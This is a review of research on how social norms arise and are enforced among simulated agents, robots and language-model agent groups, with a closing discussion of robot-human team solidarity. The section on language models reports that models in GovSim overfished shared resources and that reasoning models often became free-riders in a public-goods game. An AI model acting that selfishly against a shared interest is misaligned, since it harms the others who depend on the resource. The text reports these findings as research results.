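| It robs owners, and half the group does not | 5,897 | 5,384 |
| Nobody robs owners | 5,585 | 4,451 |
| Everybody robs owners if strong enough | 4,727 | 4,134 |
| It respects owners, and half the group does not | 2,634 | 2,800 |

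Free-riders did better than members of a fully compliant group, and agents that complied while others did not did worst. These results don't show exactly what a single agent would gain by switching, because the simulation measured averages for two fixed halves. But the situation is close to the one a company faces when it chooses software for its robots and other companies have robots in the same building.

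The mixed group of normative and strategic agents did not do well as a whole either. Its average strength was lower than that of a group with no norm, both in the earlier results (4,266 against 4,727) and in Hales's version (4,092 against 4,134). When normative agents were mixed with blind agents instead, the average was 4,673, higher than the 4,287 of an all-blind group, although the normative half were still weaker than the blind half (4,124 against 5,221).

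### Reputation

Castelfranchi and his colleagues tried to protect norm-followers by giving them a memory. A norm-follower robbed of its own food records the attacker as a cheat and from then on applies the strategic rule to it, robbing it whenever the cheat is no stronger than itself. This raised the norm-followers' strength from 2,634 to 3,764, still far below the free-riders' 5,973. The improvement almost disappeared in Hales's version, where norm-followers reached 2,870 with a memory and 2,800 without one.

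With only private memory, a norm-follower has to be a victim of each cheat before it can respond. Castelfranchi and colleagues therefore let norm-followers share their records with neighbours they did not regard as cheats. Norm-followers then reached 4,734 and free-riders fell to 4,968. In Hales's replication, the figures were 3,880 and 4,317. In both versions, sharing moved about 1,000 units per agent from free-riders to norm-followers, so this result replicated much better than the effect of private memory. Sharing narrowed the gap, but free-riders stayed ahead. Castelfranchi and colleagues also report that, without exchanging information, norm-followers never matched the cheats at any level of crowding they tested.

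These agents never lie, misidentify their attackers, or forgive. If a robot in a real building misidentified its attacker, it would spread a false accusation that nobody could withdraw.

Saam and Harrer object that the norm in these experiments never applied to the cheats, so robbing them is not a real sanction. In their own version the norm applies to everybody, and norm-followers punish any thief they see. Each time, the punisher loses 4 units and the thief loses 6. Punishing also gives norm-followers power, which increases the value of the food they find. They did slightly better than blind agents (3,717 against 3,437), but strategic agents still beat them easily (6,195 against 2,086). Saam and Harrer consider the model incomplete because power in it never decreases. In another model, described in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms Using Memes*, Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001)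 simulated agents that claim plots of land. They found that sanctions enforce respect for those claims well as long as the punisher loses nothing by punishing.

### Judging whole groups

Hales later attached reputations to groups. Every agent has a visible, permanent label, such as a colour, and norm-followers remember only which colours are bad. One theft by a red agent gives all red agents a bad reputation.

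This can spare norm-followers many thefts. With 25 free-riders and individual reputations, at least 25 thefts have to happen before every free-rider has a record. If the free-riders make up five groups of five, five thefts are enough, and if they all belong to one group, one is enough. The table shows what happened when norm-followers shared these reputations.

| What a reputation covers | Norm-followers' strength | Free-riders' strength | Inequality among norm-followers |
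|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3,880 | 4,317 | 711 |
| Ten groups, members chosen at random | 3,820 | 4,286 | 1,746 |
| Ten groups, each all of one type | 4,370 | 3,906 | 734 |
| Two groups, each all of one type | 4,559 | 3,730 | 713 |
| Two groups, with one agent from each swapped | 3,993 | 4,146 | 1,791 |

Norm-followers outperformed free-riders only when the labels matched behaviour perfectly. Sharing information was also necessary. With two perfectly sorted groups but no sharing, norm-followers reached 3,960 and free-riders 4,281.

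Swapping a single pair of agents reversed the result. The free-rider in the norm-followers' group soon robs somebody, and the victim marks the whole group as cheats. The victim then robs an innocent member of that group, who in turn marks the victim's group. Bad reputations spread until all the agents regard one another as cheats and behave strategically. This collapse is hard to see from the strength figures alone, because the gap between the two types is fairly small. But inequality among the norm-followers rose from 713 to 1,791, close to the 1,880 of a group in which nobody had the norm.

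For robots, the obvious label is the manufacturer or model. Machines with the same software behave alike, so judging them by model could work well until an owner modifies one. Hales's agents are particularly vulnerable to such exceptions because, after a single theft, they permanently treat the thief's whole group as thieves. He did not test agents that wait for several thefts before judging a group or that later revise their judgment, and he warns against applying the results directly to human societies.

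### Inequality

In the basic model, the norm makes agents more equal because strong agents can no longer take food from weak owners. Saam and Harrer argue that this effect depends on how agents get their wealth. In their model, all agents still start with 40 units, but they can have children. Two neighbouring parents pool their strength, pass it on to two children and die.

When the children inherited equal shares, inequality was lowest in the normative group, at 77, against 202 for blind and 244 for strategic agents. When one child received 90% and the other 10%, inequality was highest in the normative group, at 11,392, against 9,304 for strategic and 7,662 for blind agents. Saam and Harrer conclude that the norm increases inequality in most unequal societies, an argument they trace back to Marx.

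This result is partly due to measuring inequality by standard deviation, which grows with the amount of wealth there is to divide. The normative group was much richer than the blind group, with an average strength of 7,404 against 4,852. Dividing each group's standard deviation by its average strength gives 1.54 for normative, 1.56 for strategic and 1.58 for blind agents, so inequality relative to wealth was almost the same in all three groups. The norm increased inequality only in absolute terms, but it no longer had an equalising effect, because it prevents robbery and the inequality now came from inheritance.

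The same reservation applies to a second experiment, in which food that appeared in an agent's cell was worth more if the agent was already strong. In the most extreme run, the standard deviation was 331,122 under the norm and 192,707 under blind attack. But the normative group was more than three times as rich, so its relative inequality was 0.39, half the blind group's 0.78. Saam and Harrer advise caution about this run because its values are so large.

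### Robots that share rewards

Physical robots can also get in each other's way when each pursues only its own reward. In the 1990s Maja Matarić, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, had small wheeled robots collect metal pucks and bring them home. Discover magazine (1995) reported that robots that each tried to maximise their own score learned to find pucks but then jammed together and competed for space.

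Matarić (1997) describes how four robots learned to give way to each other and to tell others where the pucks were. Neither social rule is easy to learn by reinforcement, because a robot that gives way delays its own reward, and one that announces a find gains nothing from doing so. To solve this, Matarić had each robot broadcast by short-range radio what it was doing and what reward it was receiving. When one robot let another pass and the other then reached its goal, both received the reward. Robots could also imitate any behaviour that had just brought a neighbour a reward.

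All four robots learned both rules in more than 90% of trials, after 20 to 25 minutes on average, and the group then collected pucks faster. According to Discover, robots with the social rules brought pucks home twice as fast as those without. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from giving way, because the robots learned to share information at the same time. It also didn't include a free-rider. Sharing rewards makes yielding worthwhile only if the robot that goes first passes on the reward, and all four robots ran software that did so.

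### Social and aggressive swarms

In *Pros and cons of sociality across ecological niches*, Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues (2026) put two types of robot, social and aggressive, in competition. They simulated 50 small robots, 25 from each of two nests, searching for food in an arena ten metres square. When robots meet, one may send the other a word. The receiver either accepts the exchange or attacks, and an attack sends the first robot back to its nest. Social robots begin with a 90% chance of accepting and aggressive robots with a 10% chance.

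These chances change with experience. If the receiver already knows the word, the exchange succeeds and the two robots become more willing to deal with each other. A robot's willingness to deal with a given partner is the average of their last ten exchanges. If they have had fewer than ten, the missing ones count at the robot's starting level. One success therefore raises an aggressive robot's willingness from 0.10 to 0.19, and nine raise it to 0.91, as long as the memories are fresh. The robots cannot tell which nest another robot comes from.

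The experiment varies the robots' tendency towards aggression, which is not a norm because the robots share no standard of behaviour and do not disapprove of aggression. The results still resemble those of the food grid. Two social nests collected more food than two aggressive ones, especially when food was plentiful, because fewer robots had to stop searching and go home. The difference shrank as aggressive robots became friendlier to their nestmates. When food was scarce and spread out, the robots' behaviour made little difference because they collected items faster than new ones appeared.

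When a social nest faced an aggressive one, the social robots usually did better at first because they could explore while the aggressive robots were still driving their own nestmates home. Later the aggressive robots cooperated with each other but still attacked strangers, which gave them exclusive territory. This helped them most when food was scarce and concentrated in two small, easily guarded spots. Miletitch and colleagues conclude that when food is abundant, sociality consistently helps only if there are no aggressive competitors, and that when food is scarce, its advantage is short-lived, though valuable while food remains.

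Unlike Hales's agents, the aggressive robots came to favour their own nest without any labels, because they met their nestmates more often early on. They also gradually became friendlier to the social robots, which kept offering them exchanges. This depends on the program's assumption that an attack does not make either robot less willing to deal with the other. Miletitch and colleagues note that otherwise the early attacks would prevent the aggressive robots from becoming friendly even with their own nestmates.

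## Norms that agents learn and enforce among themselves

The agents on the food grid respected possession only because a programmer had given them the rule. Other researchers have built groups that start without a norm and arrive at one through a loop:

1. An agent observes what others do and, in some designs, which acts they punish.
2. It infers a rule that would explain what it has seen.
3. It follows the rule.
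4. It may also punish agents that break the rule.

When an agent complies with a norm and punishes violations, other agents see this and gain evidence of the norm, so a norm can grow out of chance behaviour. Suppose a few robots at a parcel counter happen to wait behind each other and block one that doesn't. A newcomer that takes this for a rule will also wait and block robots that don't, which makes the rule more obvious to the next newcomer.

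### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built reinforcement-learning agents that share a public record of punishments. Each time one agent is close enough to punish another, the record lists the two agents, what the potential punisher saw just beforehand, and whether it punished. A similar record of when drivers honk at each other could help self-driving cars adapt to local customs.

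Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates how likely the group is to punish the agent in a given image. The agent's reward then includes an extra term:

- +α if it punishes and the classifier's estimate is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes and the estimate is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not punish

This gives the agent a reason to punish as the group does, so it no longer gains by leaving the effort to other bystanders. The term does not reward compliance. Agents learn to comply because being punished lowers their reward.

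In one game, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. They can replant any patch in a different colour, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. If each patch's growth is proportional to its colour's share, a field of one colour yields three times as much as one split equally among three. The group therefore needs to agree on a colour, but half the agents earn double from red berries and half from green. Each agent also does best if it eats while others plant.

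An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes free-riders visible. Agents can zap each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a temporary mark. A target zapped again before the mark fades loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps.

Over 20 runs, the groups with classifiers converged on a dominant colour that filled more than half the field on average. They also earned more total reward than ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They zapped about as often as the ordinary learners, who also use the beam to compete for berries, so the gain must have come from changes in when and whom they zapped. In a second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean before apples would grow. The classifiers again increased the total reward, but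 this time the agents also zapped more.

Vinitsky and colleagues used the pollution game to test which parts of the design matter. Agents that learned only from punishments they personally observed did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. Shared information also helped more than private memory in the possession simulations.

The classifier also had to stop learning partway through training, because otherwise the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. The researchers are not certain why. One possible explanation is that once a group has eliminated a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifier forgets that the group punished it.

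### Silly rules

Human groups also enforce many rules that seem to protect nobody, such as dress codes. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another, and silly if it does not. Its example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Others mock the one man who makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers. A robot that learned only the useful steps of arrow-making would break the group's norms.

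Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that members of a group can learn from silly rules whether the group still enforces its rules. They simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim of a violation and another is a bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. An outsider breaks the rule only if the bystander is not a punisher. The victim gains 1 when the outsider follows an important rule and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it, but silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Members can leave the group and receive 0 from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

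Members don't know the proportion of punishers in their group, so they estimate it as a/(a + b), where a increases by one with every punisher they meet and b with every non-punisher. Confident members start with a = 30 and b = 20, which gives an estimate of 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers this estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59. After a shock to their confidence, members start with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, which also gives 0.6, but one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4. They may then leave a group worth staying in.

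Silly rules let members learn about each other without risking a loss. The simulation adds interactions over silly rules to those over important ones. If 90% of all interactions concern silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders in total for every one it sees when something is at stake. However, punishers lose a little in each interaction by signaling that they will punish.

| Actual share of punishers | Members' confidence | Effect of many silly rules |
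|---|---|---|
| 60% | High | Groups shrink and collapse more often, especially if signalling is expensive |
| 60% | Low | Groups survive better, if signalling is cheap |
| 40% | Low | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap, which spares members further losses |

In the second case, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly interactions survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

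At a signalling cost of 0.02, however, groups with many silly rules and confident members collapsed rapidly. With ten interactions for every important one, a punisher loses 0.2 per important interaction. This equals a victim's expected gain from an important interaction when 60% of members punish (0.6 − 0.4).

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that silly rules also benefit agents by giving them practice in punishing. Eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 time steps after an agent eats it, every berry that agent eats becomes worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to learn which berry harmed it.

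When a berry is taboo, any agent that eats it gets a mark that only the others can see. The target of a punishment loses 35 points. The punisher gains 15 if the target has a mark and loses 20 if it doesn't. The group therefore loses 20 points from each justified punishment and 55 from each mistaken one.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With a taboo on it, they learned in stages. They stopped punishing unmarked agents, became better at punishing agents marked for eating the berry, and then began to avoid it themselves. When Köster and colleagues also made a harmless berry taboo, agents punished more in early training and later spent less time poisoned. Their explanation is that chasing a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Among the 15 populations where only the poisonous berry was taboo, those that punished more early in training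 tended to be poisoned less later (a correlation of −0.79).

The extra taboo significantly increased the group's total reward only in the third and fourth of ten training periods, after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule keeps agents from eating a harmless berry, and a justified punishment reduces the group's total reward by the value of five healthy berries. The experiment does not show how a norm arises, because the designers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them.

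These results suggest that putting many robots among people could have a side effect. If machines such as self-driving cars on a highway ignore silly rules, people might find it harder to tell whether others still enforce the rules that matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this question but do not test it in their simulations.

### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Sanctions are not the only evidence that a norm exists. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that infer norms from what others do. Each agent has a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. After observing an action, it updates the probability with Bayes' rule:

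P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

P(action | rule) is the probability that someone would act this way if the rule were in force. The agent calculates it by planning from the other's point of view, assuming that others usually choose actions that serve their own interests within the rules.

Suppose the parcel robot gives the queueing norm a probability of 0.05, the starting value in Oldenburg and Tan's experiments. It assumes that a hurried customer would wait 30% of the time without the norm and 90% of the time with it. Each customer who waits triples the odds that the norm exists, which start at 1 to 19. After six such customers the odds are 729 to 19, a probability of 0.97, which is above the 0.95 threshold at which agents in the main experiments start to comply. If the next customer pushes in, the odds fall to a seventh, because pushing in is seven times as likely without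 the norm (70% against 10%). The probability drops to 0.85, and the robot needs to see two more customers wait before it complies again.

Waiting is evidence of a prohibition only because the robot assumes that customers would otherwise often push in. An agent can therefore learn a prohibition by watching people, but only if it has a good model of what they would do without the prohibition.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated world of apple orchards beside a river. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and more slowly as the river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations. For example, cleaners had to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty, and farmers had to give cleaners apples in return. A newcomer started with 68 candidate rules.

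The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier reinforcement-learning agents needed millions. But at the end it assigned an average probability of only 0.4 to the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the newcomer treated these failures as evidence that no such duty existed.

The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the false rules were near-duplicates, such as a duty to clean at 40% dirt as well as at 30%. Others came from coincidences. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden above that level.

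The five norms benefited the group. They raised the agents' total reward, which kept rising steadily, and few orchards dried out, whereas the share of dried-out orchards increased rapidly without the norms. The cleaning duties helped most, because a clean river let more apples grow. Prohibitions on picking apples where few were left made less difference, because agents had to give up eating apples now to save them for later.

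In a test where new agents replaced old ones, the prohibition on picking too many apples lasted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Every ten steps, agents in this experiment also changed the set of norms they were following, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

No agent in these experiments punished another. The agents complied because their designers had given them an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. A robot from another company might recognise the same norms but lack this penalty, and the group would then need sanctions to stop it from free-riding.

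### Messages and emotional signals

A sanction can be as mild as a cold look. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes *Nest*, a design that lets agents learn from hints of disapproval. The simulation has 100 agents, 30 of whom start out infected with a disease. The designers supplied the norm that infected agents must stay out of public places. In every simulated society but one, healthy agents can force violators into quarantine. Some societies also use messages that warn of punishment, displays of emotion, or hints. A hint works as both a mild emotional sanction and a warning.

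| Responses to violations | Healthy at the end | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents staying home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
| Quarantine | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Quarantine and messages | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Quarantine and emotions | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Quarantine and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

The society with hints did best on every measure. Its infected agents stayed home only slightly more often than those in the other societies with quarantine, so its much higher vaccination rate probably explains most of its advantage. No rule required vaccination, but the agents found that it benefited them, and more than 90% chose it. Tzeng and colleagues count this as a new norm.

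Two assumptions make norms easier to establish in this simulation. All signals are honest and receivers understand them, but a person might mistake a robot's pause for disapproval. The agents also share the parameters of one learned policy, so what one agent learns immediately affects the others. Robots from different manufacturers would have to learn separately, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did.

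Evidence from people also suggests that words can make punishment more effective. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) used a public-goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. According to Tzeng and colleagues' summary, combining punishment with messages about the norm led to higher and more stable cooperation among both people and simulated agents.

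### Groups of language models

Language models can discuss norms in ordinary sentences. CRSEC, which Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) present in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, was an early design for groups of such agents. It starts with a few "norm entrepreneurs", agents that write personal norms based on their own character descriptions. Each norm has a text, such as "no smoking indoors", and an importance from 1 to 100. Norms then spread as follows:

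1. An agent that sees somebody break one of its norms decides whether to start a conversation about it. Norm entrepreneurs always do.
2. The listener extracts any norm it finds in the conversation. Agents can also extract norms from their observations of others.
3. The listener checks that the norm matches what it heard or saw, is new, has the right type and does not conflict with norms it already holds.
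4. If the norm passes, the agent takes it into account when it plans its day. From time to time it merges similar norms into a more general one.

In a simulated town, every run ended with all agents accepting and following some shared norms, and conflicts almost disappeared. A habitual smoker gradually accepted the norm on smoking and later reminded another agent of it. But the design practically guaranteed persuasion, because it instructed some agents to campaign for norms and all agents to look for norms in what they heard. The agents also had no material reward to lose by complying.

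*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which language models can gain by taking more than their share of a common resource. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double in number, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best one sustained the shared resources in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other and when they considered what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

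In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a repeated public-goods game in which they could join an institution that let them pay to punish or reward others. Some conventional models kept cooperation high throughout, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often became free-riders, possibly because careful reasoning makes it easier to see that an individual earns more by keeping its money than by contributing it. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with far more capable ones, so the results do not show how current models would behave.

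The most recent work, *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a language model can learn a norm that its training could not have taught it. The model joins two others that discuss exam questions and follow an unstated rule. The study uses 48 arbitrary rules, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning, so following the rule helps the newcomer answer more questions correctly.

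A newcomer that could look back over its last ten discussions largely failed to follow the rules, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. It did much better with a separate component that inferred the norm or edited its messages to match the group's, though the results still varied widely with the type of rule and the model behind the component. The only sanction was silence, so the newcomer could tell that something was wrong but not what. Language models also had trouble inferring norms in NormGym, where a visible mark identified each offender.

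In another experiment, the group followed one enforced rule, to include a certain symbol, and had several unenforced habits, such as using the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomers copied both, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied less but did not stop, even when copying carried an explicit penalty. Oldenburg and Tan's agents similarly mistook coincidences for norms. A robot with this weakness would join the line at the parcel counter, then stop to look at the noticeboard because the people in front of it had done so.

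### Useless and harmful norms

Group enforcement can sustain bad norms as well as good ones. Wynn and colleagues point out that it can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. In Vinitsky and colleagues' design, the reward for punishing depends only on whether the group tends to punish that behaviour, not on whether the behaviour does harm. Some of their groups settled on planting blue berries, although every agent earned double from either red or green. When early behaviour happened to favour blue, the agents learned to punish anyone who planted another colour.

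The blue norm is worse than the alternatives but better than no norm. Suppose a field of one colour yields one unit of berries, shared equally, and agents lose nothing through planting or punishment. An all-red field is worth 1.5, because half the agents earn double, and an all-blue field is worth 1. A field split equally among the three colours yields a third of a unit, which is worth at most 0.56, even if every red and green berry goes to an agent that earns double from it. The blue norm is also hard to escape, because other agents punish an agent that starts planting red, and its few red patches grow slowly.

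Some norms that agents learn have no benefit. When Oldenburg and Tan put three inexperienced agents together, the agents converged on shared norms within 300 steps. Some were useful, such as a duty to clean the river, but one of the most common was "don't move when you are facing east". The agents followed it because they had an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in, whatever its content. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their design might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

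In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, members can leave a group that no longer benefits them, which is a partial safeguard against harmful rules. But they leave when too few others punish violations, so this safeguard would not lead them to leave a group that reliably enforced a harmful rule. The simulation includes no such rules. Robots that a hospital has bought also cannot leave.

Oldenburg and Tan expect emergent norms to be more beneficial if agents choose more strategically which ones to follow. Such agents would drop the rule about facing east, since they gain nothing from it. But an agent that follows only the norms that benefit it would also push in at the parcel counter. To keep the queue and drop the useless rule, it would have to consider what happens to the group when everybody breaks each norm, as the more successful agents in GovSim did.

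Robots may also preserve obsolete norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that this can happen if they learn from old material, such as children's stories from ten or twenty years ago, which may contain parenting norms that people have since given up. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier has a related weakness, because it has to stop learning to keep the norm from breaking down. In the hospital that switches to numbered tickets, robots using it could go on punishing people who walked straight to the counter when their number came up.

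## Solidarity in a team of people and robots

The agents in these simulations could gain or lose only things like energy, berries and points. A person who works beside a robot may also care how it helps. If it keeps taking over work that the person wanted to do, the two may finish a job sooner but work together less well later. *Relational Enhancement* (Wilson, Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) therefore proposes judging such a team on solidarity and prosocial concern as well as efficiency. Solidarity requires shared goals and regard for each other's interests and abilities, and prosocial concern is the team's regard for people outside it who are affected by its work.

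These three standards can conflict in the short term. A team that stops to look after an injured member gets less done that day, but the member may come back more committed. In Wilson and colleagues' example of prosocial concern, a robot and a human are moving an injured woman to an ambulance when she cries out in pain and her family insists that they stop. The team's response affects the woman and her family, and also whether people in the neighbourhood will let the team work there again.

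The paper is theoretical. Wilson and colleagues did not implement their proposed methods or measure solidarity in a real team, so their claims about people's reactions are predictions.

### Walter and Oscar

The main example takes place on a football field scattered with white and orange balls. Walter has to put the white balls in one bin, and Oscar has to put the orange ones in another. They must finish before another team is due to play. Walter finishes first and notices an orange ball nearby, while Oscar is at the far end of the field.

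If Walter were a person, most people would expect him to help, and some would find it rude if he just watched. Wilson and colleagues ask whether the same applies if Walter is a fast ball-scooping robot. The next team wants to use the field, and Walter's help would clear it sooner, provided the robot knows that orange balls go in the other bin. But Oscar might feel slow or even useless as a result, and onlookers may have views about how a robot should treat a person.

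A designer could try to settle the matter with a reward formula like NormGym's, adding one number for Oscar's dignity and another for the next team's goodwill. Wilson and colleagues object that such numbers are often fairly arbitrary and that no single set is likely to suit every situation. Rules that forbid certain actions don't remove the problem, because when every available action breaks a rule, the robot still needs numbers to choose among them.

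### Trust, liking, cohesion and cooperation

Solidarity overlaps with several other qualities of a team, but each of them can exist without it.

Wilson and colleagues treat trust and consideration for teammates as separate parts of solidarity. Suppose the robot Walter never touches an orange ball. After a few weeks, its teammate Oscar is confident that it never will, and he leaves Walter unattended. If Oscar then sprains his ankle and Walter still stands idle, Oscar can trust Walter to do what he expected, but Walter isn't adjusting to what Oscar can and can't do.

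**Liking.** People can enjoy a robot's company without thinking it's a good partner. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment by Ragni and colleagues in which participants rated a robot that made errors worse than one that made none, yet enjoyed the interaction more. Oscar might be amused when Walter drops balls, even if Walter never adapts to him. Conversely, two colleagues who dislike each other can still cover for each other's weaknesses.

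*I–C–E Framework* (Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten, 2020) describes cohesion as the degree to which a group is actually unified, and traces the idea to the forces that keep members in a group. A highly cohesive group can make bad decisions because its members value agreement above everything else. The psychologist Irving Janis explained the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger this way, since safety concerns got lost in the discussion. A close-knit team can still ignore a member's warning and so fail to use what that member knows.

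Walter and Oscar cooperate if they each clear their own share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023) gives an example of cooperation without solidarity, in which investment bankers work together every day but would not put aside their own interests to help one another.

People also distinguish some of these qualities in questionnaires. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, participants felt more like part of a group with robots on their own side than with humans on the other side, but their ratings of cooperation did not differ significantly.

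Some philosophers would hesitate to apply the word "solidarity" to Walter. On Andrea Sangiovanni's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, people in solidarity identify with each other and pursue a shared goal to overcome some adversity. They also commit themselves to sharing each other's fates and not bypassing each other's will. Walter can avoid bypassing Oscar's will by asking before it acts, but it does not share his fate if it loses nothing when he gets into trouble. Wilson and colleagues define solidarity by how a team works, so their definition does not require the robot to have feelings or a stake in the outcome.

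### Three norms for helping

Wilson and colleagues propose three social norms that could guide Walter. When the situation meets a norm's conditions, the robot may prefer the action that the norm recommends. All three require that Walter has nothing else to do, that it can do the action, and that nobody else is already doing it. The action must therefore be something like clearing one particular ball, since Oscar is already clearing the orange balls as a whole.

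| Norm | What Walter does | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request permission | Asks Oscar, and helps if he agrees | Nobody expects Walter to help, and it is desirable for Oscar to trust Walter more |
| Subordinate assistance | Helps without asking | Walter is Oscar's subordinate, and the action is trivial and carries little risk for Walter |
| Respect for others | Helps so that the field is free in time | Another team has reserved the field, Oscar will not finish in time alone, and help will make the difference |

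The paper also states these conditions as formulas, and two of the formulas are the wrong way round. One is the test of whether the robot is capable of the action, which appears in all three norms as

Req(α) − Cap(R) ≠ ∅

Req(α) is the set of things that action α requires, and Cap(R) is the set of things the robot can do. Subtracting Cap(R) from Req(α) leaves the requirements that the robot cannot meet. The printed condition for offering help is that this remainder is not empty (≠ ∅), but it should be that the remainder is empty (= ∅). Suppose that clearing an orange ball requires gripping it and recognising its colour. If Walter can do both, the remainder is empty, so the printed condition is false and Walter does not offer to help. If Walter cannot recognise orange, one requirement remains and the condition is true. A robot with the printed formula would therefore offer help only with tasks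 it could not do.

The other error is in the last condition of the norm of respect for others:

completionTime(α) > startTime(ρ)

Here ρ is the next team's reservation. According to the accompanying description, the action will be complete in time, which requires ≤ instead of >. If the next team has the field from 7:00, the printed formula is true when Walter finishes at 7:05 and false when it finishes at 6:55.

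Even with the sign corrected, the condition concerns only Walter's own action. He would satisfy it if he picked up one ball by 6:55 and left twenty others on the grass. Wilson and colleagues write that the action should be likely to make the field available in time, so the formula needs the time when the whole field will be clear if Walter helps.

The three norms also have different effects on the team. Subordinate assistance finishes the job faster and frees Oscar for other things, and he learns that he can count on Walter without having to ask. But if Oscar demeans his robot subordinate, even as a joke, people watching may find it troubling. Respect for others allows flexible timing. If the next team is running late, Walter can leave Oscar to work alone and help only when the players start to arrive. This works only if few enough balls are left by then for the two of them to clear the field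 quickly.

More than one norm can apply at once. Suppose Walter is Oscar's subordinate and the next team arrives in ten minutes. Under two of the norms, Walter should help straight away. Under the third, it should ask first, unless a subordinate's role already creates an expectation that it will help. Wilson and colleagues don't rank the norms. Oscar's view of Walter could also matter. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues argue in *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise* that conflicts in such teams depend on whether the person sees the robot as a tool or as a teammate. Someone who sees Walter as a tool may find its questions pointless.

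### Mental simulation

The norms' conditions mostly describe the situation in which Walter chooses. To account for what happens afterwards, Wilson and colleagues propose mental simulation, in which the robot predicts the consequences of each action, including people's reactions. To estimate long-term effects, it repeats the simulation, starting each run where the last one ended.

Suppose Walter does nothing once it has finished its own balls. At the end of the first run, Oscar expects slightly more strongly that Walter will keep to its own share. The next run starts from that expectation and strengthens it. After enough runs, Oscar trusts Walter not to do more than it is instructed to do. Wilson and colleagues compare this trust to that of a trainer who can leave a cooked steak within reach of a well-trained dog.

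They then give Walter three options: do nothing, help without asking, or ask permission. If it asks, Oscar may agree, refuse or not respond, and if he doesn't respond, Walter asks again. This produces six end states, labelled A to F. Three of them carry most of the argument:

- In A, Walter helps without asking. This is the fastest outcome.
- In B, Walter helps after Oscar agrees, which takes slightly longer.
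- In F, Walter does nothing and Oscar finishes alone.

The difference in efficiency between A and F may be small in a single run, but it grows with repetition. Solidarity can depend on differences that barely affect efficiency. If Walter sometimes asks and sometimes helps without asking, the team loses almost no time compared with a robot that always helps at once, but Oscar can't tell whether Walter will ask next time.

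A further simulation includes the next team. Walter either helps, so that the field is clear on time, or does nothing, so that Oscar finishes late. The other team may also be on time or late. Wilson and colleagues predict these reactions:

| Walter | Next team arrives | Next team's reaction | Oscar's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | On time | Appreciates that the field is ready | Glad to be done on time, but a little sad that he did not finish his share himself |
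| Helps | Late | Appreciative or indifferent | Thinks the help was unnecessary and regrets it |
| Does nothing | On time | Annoyed | Embarrassed and guilty |
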